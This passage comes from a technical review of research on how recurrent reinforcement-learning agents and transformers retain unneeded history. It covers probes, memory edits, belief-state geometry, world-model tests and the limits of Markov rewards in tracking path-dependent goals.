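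However, the measure can overestimate how far back agents look. On a task where the agent has to repeat what it saw one step earlier, the GRU agents scored 98% of the maximum, but their measured look-back was 8.4 steps. At least part of the overestimate comes from the formula, which averages an observation's effect over every later output but measures its distance from the end of the window. If each output depended only on the observation just before it, *w*ₜ would be proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*). With a window of 50 steps, *ρ* would then be 10.9, although the true look-back was 1. A measured look-back near ten in CartPole is therefore consistent with an agent that uses only one past observation.

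The behavioural test is easier to interpret. At every step, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues rebuilt the hidden state from only the most recent observations and checked how well the agent played. In CartPole, the GRU and LSTM agents reached their best scores with the present observation alone. The LEM agent needed four observations, and the LinOSS agent did best with 64, the longest window they tried. So the LSTM agent's success didn't depend on the past, even though its outputs were sensitive to it.

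The LinOSS result is harder to explain. The agent may rely on old observations to make decisions, or the rebuilt memory may be unfamiliar to it, as MemJev's cleared memory may have been.

### Good scores with a full memory

It would be convenient if surplus history always showed up as a lower score. In the Arcade games it may do so. Wang and colleagues compared each agent with a version that had no memory, using the fully visible games. They call the difference in return the *memory bias*:

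bias = *J*(with memory, fully visible) − *J*(without memory, fully visible)

On average across the games, every kind of memory lowered the score. Value smearing is one possible cause, but the researchers say this would be difficult to prove. A memory module also adds weights and makes training harder, which could lower the score even if the agent stored nothing it didn't need.

Agents with different memories can also get similar scores. On the partly visible games, two of the recurrent designs had almost identical average returns, 0.469 and 0.471, because two differences between them cancelled out. One lost 0.090 less than the other when the games hid information, but its memory bias was 0.091 worse.

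A robotics experiment found a much smaller penalty. *μVLA* (2026) adds 64 memory tokens to OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements and keeps no memory between steps. The modified model reads and rewrites these tokens at every step. On five tasks that hide something the robot needs, average success rose from 42% to 84% with the best training method.

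LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which the current view contains all the information the robot needs. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| LIBERO tasks | No memory | Memory trained through eight steps | Memory as a running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6 | 93.0 | 70.8 |
| Object | 98.4 | 99.4 | 64.4 |
| Goal | 97.9 | 96.6 | 6.6 |
| Long | 94.5 | 95.8 | 37.2 |
| Average | 97.1 | 96.2 | 44.8 |

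In the middle version, training could adjust what the model wrote to memory according to its effects up to eight steps later. This lowered the average score by less than one percentage point. The version that did best on the memory tasks was trained on effects only up to two steps later, and the LIBERO results don't include it. The last version blended each new memory into the old one at a fixed rate, with no training signal passing from one step to the next, and it did far worse. Recurrence can therefore be nearly harmless on tasks that don't need it, depending on how the memory is trained.

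A robot that succeeds 96.2% of the time may still have stored history in its memory. That history has no effect on success if the robot never reads it. Even if it influences actions, it may do no harm if it usually favours the same movement as the camera image. One test of whether the robot used its memory replaced the memory tokens with random noise, and success on a colour-recall task fell from 94% to 9%. But the test covered only tasks that required memory, so the contents of the memory on LIBERO remain unknown.

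One indirect clue comes from changing how often the model updates its memory. The model predicts eight movements at a time, and in the main tests it carried out only the first before looking again and updating its memory. When it carried out all eight first, success fell from 95.8% to 5.4% on the Long tasks and from 96.6% to 35.8% on the Goal tasks. OpenVLA-OFT normally carries out eight movements at a time without such a drop. *μVLA* attributes the drop to the memory being updated too rarely. If that is right, the contents of the memory strongly affected the robot's behaviour on tasks that required no memory. Retraining might instead have made the later movements in each block less reliable. Giving the robot a memory from another LIBERO episode, while still letting it look after every movement, would help to show which explanation is right.

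### Remembering a plan

Even an agent that can see everything has a benign reason to carry information forward. Working out what to do takes computation, and storing partial results means the agent doesn't have to start again at every step.

The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The whole board is always visible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent agent that learned the game from reward, without an explicit model of how the board changes. Each of the agent's three recurrent layers runs three times per move and has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square.

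Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. They labelled the squares using the agent's later moves. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for that square in one layer of the agent's memory, yet it did far better than a probe given the raw board around the square. The memory therefore contained predictions about the agent's future moves, which together formed a plan.

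A probe could decode a plan even if the agent worked it out afresh at every step. To test whether the agent used earlier steps, Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes. The board didn't change, but the decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour better and better. A network that started from scratch at each step would have produced the same plan every time, so the agent must have been building on computation from earlier steps. In some levels, the plan first sent a box along an obvious but blocked route and then switched to a longer one.

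To test whether the plan controlled behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They then edited its memory using the directions the probes had learned. They added the direction for "never" on the short route, and the direction for moving along the long route at its start.

| Edited plan | Agent took the long route | Same edit with random directions |
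|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| A box's path | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

The ranges cover the three layers. The plan also became readable at about the stage of training when the agent began to benefit from extra time to think.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. They looked at its 96 individual *channels*, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. Of these, 59 carry parts of the plan. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

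The network starts its plan by marking a few squares near the boxes and targets. Small patterns of weights then extend these marks one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. Some channels store moves for later, so when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network can hold the second box's move until the first has passed.

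Taufeeque and colleagues then removed what the plan channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from a single observation. This lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 plan channels chosen at random.

So the agent relies heavily on memory in a game whose required memory is zero. This can happen because required memory is defined by the information the agent needs, with no limit on computation. The current board always determines a best move, but this network passes through only nine layers of computation per step, and hard puzzles take more than that. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet, a feedforward network that sees only the current board, so an agent with enough computation in a single step may not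 need to carry a plan forward.

Whether a stored plan counts as excess history depends on whether the board alone determines it. If every route to a given board leads to the same finished plan, the plan contains no extra information about the route. An agent with enough time could work out the plan from the board, so storing it adds zero bits to what the agent can already see, although it adds usable information in Xu and colleagues' sense.

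But two histories can also leave the agent with different plans at the same board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network tends to choose whichever route links a box to a target first. If two routes are equally good, the agent's choice might depend on how it reached the present board, because it may have started planning one of them on the way. In that case, its memory holds a fact about the past that the task doesn't require, and that fact affects its next move. This makes the policy path-dependent, but it gives no reason to think that the agent prefers one past to another.

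Having the agent wait could help distinguish a stored plan from a record of its route. If two copies of the agent reach the same board by different routes and then stand still, their unfinished plans should tend to become more alike, but we wouldn't expect records of their routes to do so. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because two equally good plans could both persist.

### Reducing an agent to a small machine

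Earlier work tried to find out what recurrent agents use their memory for by replacing it with something small enough to draw. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) did this for agents trained on six Atari games. The method trains small networks to compress the agent's hidden state and its observations into short codes whose entries can take only a few values. With these codes, the agent becomes a *Moore machine*, which has a finite set of states, each with one action, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the newest observation. A standard procedure then merges states that always lead to the same actions.

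For Pong, the machine had 373 states and 372 distinct observations before merging. Afterwards it had 3 states and 10 observations, and it still achieved the perfect score of 21. Before merging, there was almost exactly one state for each observation, which suggests that the states mostly recorded the current screen rather than unneeded history. The three remaining states need not involve memory either, because a Moore machine attaches each action to a state, so even an agent with no memory needs one state for every action it uses. The analysis concluded that the Pong agent made no significant use of memory.

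*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) also found agents that did the reverse and ignored their observations. In Bowling, the agent plays a fixed sequence of actions whatever the screen shows, so its memory has to track its place in the sequence. The two games show that a visible screen doesn't determine how much an agent will use its memory. A fixed sequence can earn a good score if the game always unfolds in the same way, and training then does little to favor a policy that responds to the screen.

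These machines describe how an agent uses its memory, not everything the memory contains. Merging removes any distinction between histories if it never affects an action, so it removes all the excess history that an agent stores but doesn't use. The short codes may have dropped faint traces of history even before merging. The 2020 paper also found that the smallest machine was a poor starting point for understanding how an agent makes its decisions.

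### Making memory expensive

If surplus history can disturb later decisions, one remedy is to make agents pay for the information they use. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine proposed a well-known version of this idea in *Robust Predictable Control* (2021). Their agent turns each state *s*ₜ into a code *z*ₜ and chooses its action from the code. A second network, *m*, tries to predict each code from the previous code and action. Training then charges the agent for

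log *φ*(*z*ₜ | *s*ₜ) − log *m*(*z*ₜ | *z*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁)

where *φ* gives the probability of the code once the agent has seen the state. The average charge is small when the past already predicts the code well. It is large when the agent takes in something new. The agent can keep the cost down by using less detail, and also by steering toward situations that are easy to predict.

This makes a policy simpler, but it penalizes new information from the present and lets the agent use its past without penalty. An agent trained this way has a reason to rely more on what it already knows, which is useful when observations are missing or unreliable but less useful when its memory is out of date. A penalty on excess history would have to apply to what the memory carries beyond the present observation, *H*(*C* | *O*) in the earlier notation.

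Li and colleagues' penalty on the entropy of the memory code was closer to this. It reduced the surplus, but a stronger penalty also made the robot fail more often. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest, as future work, penalizing a long look-back during training. Such a penalty would probably need a different formula because of how their measure treats an agent that looks back one step.

A simpler approach is to cut off old history when the agent runs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tried this with larger LEM agents and used the look-back of smaller ones to choose how many observations to keep. On a version of CartPole with noise and hidden information, the normalized score was 0.95 when they rebuilt the memory from about 14 recent observations and 0.47 when the memory ran continuously. On a task that required repeating an observation from ten steps earlier, the scores were 0.98 and 0.56.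 Old history may have hurt performance in both cases. However, the lower scores come from the end of training, when agents may still be taking random actions, so the comparison may overstate the benefit. Halving the number of observations kept on the repetition task left too little history and reduced the score to 0.05.

A smaller memory has a similar drawback. Wang and colleagues varied the size of the memory in two Arcade games. More complex memories tended to do worse when everything was visible, but did better when some of the game was hidden.

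Compression could also remove a useful plan. A perfect penalty on *H*(*C* | *O*) would not apply to a plan that follows from the board, but a penalty on the memory's total entropy would penalize that plan just as it penalizes an old lane. A Sokoban agent that dropped its plan to save memory would solve far fewer puzzles unless it could do more computation at each step.

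## What do transformers retain about the route to a state?

Transformers trained only to predict the next token also learn something close to a belief state, but their outputs can differ when two routes lead to the same state. Much of the evidence comes from models trained on artificial sequences, board games and taxi rides, where researchers can calculate the correct state after every sequence.

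### Beliefs that form a fractal

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on token sequences from a process called Mess3. The process has three hidden states, which the transformer does not receive as input. At each step, the process emits one of three tokens, A, B or C, and may move to another state. Each state favours a different token.

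Suppose the process stays in its state 70% of the time and moves to each of the others 15% of the time. It then emits its current state's most likely token 60% of the time and each other token 20% of the time. At first all three states are equally likely. After A and then B, an ideal observer gives them probabilities of 32%, 51% and 17%. After B and then A, the probabilities are 51%, 32% and 17%. Order was excess history for the coin with an unknown bias, but it matters here because the process may have changed state since the first token.

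Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. Each token *x* moves the point by a fixed rule:

*η′* = *η T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*η T*⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

This is the belief update from the maze in matrix form, without actions. The belief *η* is a row of three probabilities, *T*⁽ˣ⁾ holds the chance of moving from each state to each other state while emitting *x*, and **1** is a column of ones. Each of the three rules maps the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted region of itself. The set of reachable beliefs is therefore a fractal, made of three shrunken copies of itself, each of which contains three smaller copies, and so on.

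Shai and colleagues ran every possible input through the trained transformer and recorded the 64 numbers in its final residual stream at each position. They then used ordinary linear regression to find the map that best turned those activations *a* into the correct beliefs *b*:

*b* ≈ *Wa* + *c*

The mapped activations reproduced the fractal in detail. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it didn't come from the architecture alone. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the best map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

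This is good evidence that the activations contain the belief, but it doesn't show whether they also contain excess history, because the map uses only two dimensions of a 64-dimensional space. Mess3 also allows little excess history, since different sequences generally lead to different beliefs, so there are few matched-state pairs to compare.

### When two beliefs predict the same next token

Shai and colleagues' second process is more informative. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. Someone who begins watching partway through also has to work out where each group of three starts. There are 36 possible beliefs, and many give the same prediction for the next token.

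Suppose an observer knows that the process has just emitted the first bit of a group. The second bit is random regardless of the first, so the first bit's value is excess history for predicting the next token. The observer needs that value one step later to predict the third bit, much as Li and colleagues' grasping robot had to retain cues while it waited. More generally, if two beliefs give different predictions about any part of the future, some sequence of further tokens will lead to a point where they give different predictions for the next token. A network that had already merged the two beliefs would predict less well at that point.

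The transformer did represent such beliefs differently. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between the transformer's representations of them, while differences in next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. But the researchers could recover the full set of beliefs only by joining the activations from all the layers. The final layer needs to supply only the next-token prediction, so it can drop distinctions that earlier layers made.

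Many sequences lead to each belief here, so matched-state pairs are plentiful. The regression doesn't test whether the activations also distinguish between these sequences, but a probe could. The activations almost certainly differ at least slightly, by the injectivity theorem described earlier, and the probe would measure how readable the difference is.

Shai and colleagues point out that the argument for keeping beliefs is weaker for transformers than for recurrent networks. A transformer can look up the first bit when it has to predict the third, but a recurrent network can't recover the first bit once it has dropped it. They cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the task perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs. They didn't test whether their trained network uses the beliefs they found.

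### How attention builds a belief

Belief updates are recursive, since each new belief depends on the previous one, but attention processes all earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer works around this mismatch on Mess3.

Its attention head starts from what an observer would believe without seeing anything, then adds a separate correction for each token so far:

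*P*(*S*_d) + Σₛ [*P*(*S*_d | *z*ₛ) − *P*(*S*_d)]

*S*_d is the hidden state at the current position *d*, and *z*ₛ is the token at position *s*. Each correction ignores all the other tokens. For A followed by B, with the probabilities used above, the formula gives about 35%, 53% and 13%, compared with the correct 32%, 51% and 17%. The two sets differ because the formula adds pieces of evidence, while Bayesian updating multiplies them. After attention, the activations form a fractal that matches the formula and differs visibly from the correct one. The next part of the layer, which handles each position separately, reshapes it into nearly the correct fractal.

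The transformer gives older tokens less weight. If *x* is the chance of moving to each of the other states, the weight is multiplied by 1 − 3*x* at each step. With *x* = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, so a token five steps back has 5% of its original weight. Information about an old state goes out of date at the same rate in Mess3. When *x* is 1/3, every state is equally likely to come next, so old tokens don't help predict it. The attention head has learned to discount the past about as much as the task justifies, at least in the middle range of settings, where the formula fits closely.

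When *x* is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so a token's influence has to change sign from one step to the next. A single attention head can't do this because attention weights are never negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that in this range a one-head transformer learned an incomplete version of the belief geometry and predicted less well, while a two-head transformer matched the theory.

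### Looking back instead of carrying forward

These results are hard to compare with those for recurrent agents because a transformer can look back at its history. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that, because of this ability, ordinary training gives a transformer no incentive to compress its history into the current vector.

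Excess history is hard to measure in a transformer because its layers can retrieve information from earlier tokens. If the whole context counts as memory, every transformer whose context contains the complete episode holds all of its history. If only the current vector counts, the measure can miss what a later layer retrieves from an earlier token. A probe's failure to find the starting lane is therefore better evidence of forgetting in a recurrent agent's hidden state than at one layer of a transformer.

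Teoh and colleagues try to restore the pressure to compress. They train a small second network to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from its current one and the next token. They prove that if this prediction and the ordinary next-token prediction are both perfect, the current vector is enough to predict the entire future. In that case, the vector gives the probabilities for the next token, the vector and that token give the next vector, and so on to the end of the sequence.

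The theorem doesn't rule out excess history, because a vector that held an exact copy of the history would also meet both conditions. The evidence for more compact representations comes from the experiments, where Teoh and colleagues report better compression than with ordinary training.

Comparing outputs across matched-state pairs avoids the question of where the memory is, and it works for either kind of network.

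### Two routes to the same intersection

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents such a test for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Two sequences that lead to the same state should allow exactly the same continuations, while two that lead to different states should differ in at least one continuation they allow.

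A model can pass a next-token check without tracking the state. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A model that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

Their *compression* measure starts with two sequences that reach the same state. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after the first sequence, using only tokens that the model assigns a probability above 1%. They then check whether every token stays above 1% when the same continuations follow the second sequence. If any token fails this check, the pair scores zero.

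The *distinction* measures use two sequences that reach different states, *q*₁ and *q*₂. The *boundary* between these states is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from *q*₁ and illegal from *q*₂. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that separates the two states.

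Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence began with the origin and destination, so a state consisted of the current intersection and the destination. They also tested two existing models of the board game Othello. A perfect model would score 1.00 throughout.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
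|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides by the shortest route | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks through the streets | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic Othello games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three taxi models chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and linear probes could read the current intersection from their activations with at least 91% accuracy. But when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with random legal ones, the model trained on shortest routes produced a valid ride only 8% of the time. The model trained on random walks produced a valid ride 74% of the time even with 75% of its turns replaced.

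In a compression failure, a model gives different outputs after two sequences that end in the same state. The difference must come from the route, so the failure shows that the model both stores information about its past and uses it, whereas a successful probe shows only that the information is stored.

The size of that response is harder to judge, because the test applies a 1% probability threshold. A token with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a failure. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.01%, the random-walk model's score in that comparison rose from 0.46 to 0.79. At 0.0001% it reached 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because the model accepted far too many continuations. The model also scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn, so the disagreements came after that turn.

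Some dependence on the route may also help the model do what it was trained to do. The order of moves in a championship game might reveal something about the players that helps predict their next move, even when two games reach the same board. This can't explain everything about the championship model, because only 5% of its games were valid when random legal moves replaced 10% of its choices.

### The right position and the wrong turn

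Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk taxi model and reached a more favourable conclusion. They found a separate direction for almost every intersection, and at the best layer they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Editing the encoded position to put the taxi next to its destination could make the model choose the turn that reaches the destination from the new position.

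The model tracks its position by reading the positions it encoded at several recent tokens. Erasing those earlier positions made the current intersection harder to decode, while erasing the earlier moves did not. The model therefore relies on a running estimate of its position, somewhat as a recurrent network would, even though the complete list of moves remains in its context.

Beckmann and colleagues then examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection. In the failed pairs, the model went wrong after the routes met, as the ride continued.

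They trace these errors to crowding. The model represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their directions overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make the signal for another intersection stronger, and the model may then favour a turn that is legal only there. The signal is weaker when the destination is far away or the route is hard to predict, and much weaker when a long ride is still far from its destination, which is rare in the training data.

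To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, which made the continuations longer. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although both routes still decoded to the correct intersection in 99.8% of cases. Across seven ranges of distance, compression fell as illegal moves became more common, with a correlation of −0.96.

Two routes to the same intersection can leave different activations, even when the intersection is decoded correctly after both. The strength of the position signal depends partly on how predictable the route was, so the activations retain information about the past that the task doesn't need. This information can change a later turn by making an error more likely, but that gives no reason to think that the model favours one route over another.

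Many of the errors are harmless. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar representations, so a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the true one. The model has partly grouped intersections by the moves available next, while keeping them distinct enough to navigate.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) measures compression in neurons instead of outputs. For two prompts that lead to the same state, it divides the number of neurons active after both by the number active after either. It concludes that transformers that work through a problem step by step recover the underlying states even in their neurons. A high ratio suggests that the two routes leave similar activations, but the same neurons could still be active to different degrees, which could preserve some record of the route.

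### Showing a model the board or the moves

A simple way to study how history affects agents is to change their input. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained language models to solve Sudoku, Sokoban and Futoshiki (a number puzzle with inequality signs) one move at a time. One version received only the current board. A second received the starting board and the list of moves since then, and a third received the current board and all earlier boards and moves.

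Each model first learned from example solutions and then from a reward for solving the puzzle. The models had to give each move without writing out their reasoning, because otherwise they tended to work out future boards themselves. During testing, a separate model predicted the board after each move. The table gives average success rates in per cent, first on puzzles like those in training and then on harder ones.

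| Model and input | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, current board | 97.1 / 77.8 | 76.1 / 31.6 | 75.0 / 42.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, starting board and moves | 93.5 / 69.2 | 2.3 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, current board and history | 91.1 / 71.2 | 57.4 / 30.2 | 44.4 / 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, current board | 86.0 / 56.4 | 89.7 / 66.9 | 79.8 / 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, starting board and moves | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 61.3 / 24.9 |
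| Qwen2.5-3B, current board and history | 83.0 / 57.1 | 43.6 / 20.4 | 67.4 / 25.2 |

A model given only the starting board and the moves has to work out the current position before it can choose a move, and without written reasoning it must do this in a single pass through the network. The gap between the first two versions therefore doesn't measure the harm done by excess history.

The first and third versions make a better comparison. Both include the current board, which contains everything the model needs, so they differ only in the unnecessary history. Adding the history lowered success on all the familiar puzzles and on most of the harder ones. On harder Sudoku with Qwen2.5-3B, the model with the history did very slightly better, and on harder Sokoban with Qwen3-4B the difference was also small.

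Yuan and Xie attribute the disadvantage of seeing the history to learning. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of moves, and a model that sees them has to learn that many of them call for the same action. This is reflected in their error bounds for reward-based training, which depend on how well the training runs cover the histories if the model sees them, and the boards if it doesn't. The disadvantage became smaller or unclear when the models learned only from example solutions. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-3B solved 62.0% of familiar Sudoku puzzles with the history and 51.3% without it.

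Yuan and Xie also tested which parts of its input the third version of Qwen3-4B used after training. Without the current board, its success rate fell almost to zero on all three puzzles. With only the current board, it fell from 89.1% to 39.2% on Sudoku, from 58.2% to 3.1% on Sokoban and from 44.2% to 26.6% on Futoshiki. They conclude that the model relies mainly on the current board and comparatively little on the history.

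The Sokoban result doesn't fit that conclusion well. The model lost almost all of its ability when its history was removed, although another model with the same architecture had learned to play better without any history. Perhaps the first model used its past moves as notes on an unfinished plan, like the plans that recurrent Sokoban agents carry forward. Or the shorter prompt may have been unfamiliar, as a cleared memory may have been for MemJev. Replacing the history with another legal route to the same board would test whether the particular route matters while keeping the format familiar.

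None of these tests examined activations, so they don't show what the models stored. But showing a model only the board, as in one version, is a strong safeguard against dependence on the route, because the model then gets no information about the route except traces left on the board.

### Beliefs and plans in a language-model agent

Project Telos, which studies how to tell what goals an AI agent has, examined the internals of one agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to move through small mazes to a goal square. The model saw the whole maze as text and reasoned before choosing each step.

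The researchers trained probes to label each square of the maze from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70% of the time overall. In one setting it reached 76%, while a linear probe reached 39%. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but were poor at locating walls. After the model had reasoned, map accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the model's next action became easier to decode.

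These maps help interpret the agent's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one. An observer who saw only the moves might conclude that the agent wasn't trying to reach the goal, when it may have been trying but had the goal's location slightly wrong. In another test, the agent picked up a key in 17% of runs although there was no door to open. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. Such a habit comes from training rather than from the route the agent took.

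The evidence that the agent uses the decoded information is weak. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from mazes where the agent or goal was in another square. This changed the agent's choices only when they replaced activations at all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the maze or the token just before the action. Replacing activations at a single layer, at the kind of token they probed, had no effect.

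The probes covered the present maze and future actions. Only a preliminary experiment examined how the agent uses its past. In that experiment, fog hid parts of the maze until the agent came near them. The agent often retraced its steps or headed for dead ends it had already found, even though the prompt included its earlier observations and actions. Its written reasoning almost never mentioned past actions. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made similar mistakes. These agents had the history they needed in their prompts but used it poorly, although written reasoning is an incomplete guide to what a model uses.

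### Looking for past actions

A probe for past actions would have to avoid several easy ways to succeed. A *decision transformer*, for example, is an agent trained to continue recorded episodes, which it receives as a sequence of observations, actions and the reward still to be earned. Because its previous actions are among its inputs, the probe has to read them at the token where the agent chooses its next action and compare only matched-state pairs, as with the lane in the maze.

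The recorded episodes may also make the past useful to the agent. If they come from both a cautious and a reckless driver, earlier actions help identify the driver and so predict what that driver will do next. The reward available from the present state may not depend on which driver it was. As with the Othello championship games, an agent can need history to imitate the data even when it doesn't need that history to do the task well.

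The baselines for a language-model agent should include the same model before it learned the task, not just a network with random weights. Pretraining on text has already trained the agent's model to keep track of what came earlier.

Testing whether an agent uses its record of the route is easier in a transformer than in a recurrent agent, because much of that record is ordinary text. An experimenter can rewrite the earlier turns to describe another legal route to the same square, then compare the probabilities of the next action. This state swap requires no knowledge of how the network stores its past. Blocking attention from the final token to the earlier turns would help locate the effect, although information about the route could still reach that token through the tokens in between.

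## Does stored history lead to path-dependent goals?

Stored history makes path-dependent behaviour possible, but doesn't make it likely. Even when an agent's behaviour depends on its route, the agent may not have a goal about the route. In two well-documented failures, agents appeared attached to a route or a guide, but they were making too little use of their history.

### What an action can reveal about the past

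Let *S* be the task state, *H* the history and *A* the agent's action. Let *M* be everything the agent has to go on when it acts, meaning its memory and its current observation. If the history can affect the action only through *M*, then

*I*(*A*; *H* | *S*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *H* | *S*)

Both sides compare only histories that end in the same task state. The left side is the number of bits the action reveals about which of those histories occurred, and the right side is the number of bits in *M* about the same thing. The proof takes one line:

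*I*(*A*; *H* | *S*) ≤ *I*(*A*, *M*; *H* | *S*) = *I*(*M*; *H* | *S*)

The action can't reveal more about the history than *M* does. The agent computes the action from *M*, perhaps with some randomness unrelated to the history, so someone who already knows *M* learns nothing more about the history from seeing the action.

In one matched-state pair from the two-lane maze, the agent is at the junction, the goal is to the north, the sign was reliable, and the two histories differ only in the lane. If the agent always turns north after the left lane but turns south one time in ten after the right, its turn carries 0.05 bits about the lane, so *M* must carry at least 0.05 bits. A memory that records the lane perfectly carries 1 bit, about twenty times as much. But the agent could produce the same behavior with much less, by keeping a single flag that it raises in one out of ten right-lane episodes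 and turning south whenever the flag is up.

Suppose the agent records the lane perfectly and always turns north. The right side is then 1 bit and the left side is zero. Stored history is therefore necessary for a path-dependent policy but not sufficient.

The right side also includes history that the task requires, such as what an unreliable sign showed, unless the comparisons on both sides are limited to histories that support the same belief.

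### Records kept in the world

*M* includes the current observation, so an overseer who searches only the agent's internal memory could miss part of it. The agent could keep a record of its history in the world, through its own position or in a note that it reads later. Its hidden state might then contain nothing about the past until it observes the record again.

Whether this counts as path dependence depends on how the experimenter defines the task state. If the definition includes the note, two histories that leave different notes are not a matched-state pair, so comparing matched pairs will never show that the agent acts on its past. The comparison can show this if the experimenter leaves the note out of the task state because it has no bearing on the task. Exchanging notes as well as memories between episodes covers both cases.

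### Goals that need a record and goals that don't

A path-dependent goal ranks whole trajectories, but reinforcement learning usually uses a more limited *Markov reward*, which the agent receives at each step based on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The agent then maximizes the total reward.

Some path-dependent goals fit this format easily. To make an agent prefer the left lane, a designer can give it a small reward for every left-lane square, and the agent will go left if it can choose its lane. By the time it reaches the junction, it has already collected the reward, and nothing about the coming turn depends on that reward, so the agent doesn't need to remember its lane. The goal is path-dependent but leaves no excess history to find.

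A goal that links two moments is different. Suppose the agent should turn north if it came by the left lane and south if it came by the right, and the state at the junction doesn't include the lane. Write *r* for the reward from each part of the trip. The first requirement is

*r*(left) + *r*(north) > *r*(left) + *r*(south)

so north must pay more than south. The second is

*r*(right) + *r*(south) > *r*(right) + *r*(north)

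so south must pay more than north. No Markov reward can do both. An agent with this goal has to bring 1 bit about its lane to the junction, in its memory or in the world.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study such limits in general for three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they prove that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward captures. They also give efficient algorithms that, for a task in a finite environment, construct a suitable reward or determine that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that the theorem rests on one counterexample for each type of task and doesn't establish in general which tasks no Markov reward can capture.

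A task that no Markov reward can express may not require memory. One of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Two policies do this, but any reward that makes both of them optimal also makes the other two policies optimal. Each acceptable policy maps the current state to an action, so the agent doesn't need to remember anything. Another such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, which an agent can do by always going east. No reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state neither of them reaches, so some failures don't concern observable behaviour.

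Reward machines show more directly what memory a goal might need. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe them as finite state machines that specify a reward and make its structure visible to the learner. For the lane-matching goal, the machine would start in a neutral state, switch to "left" or "right" when the agent enters a lane, and use that state to decide which turn to reward. Adding the machine's state to the agent's position makes the reward Markov again. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) likewise describes the machine as keeping enough memory to make the reward Markov.

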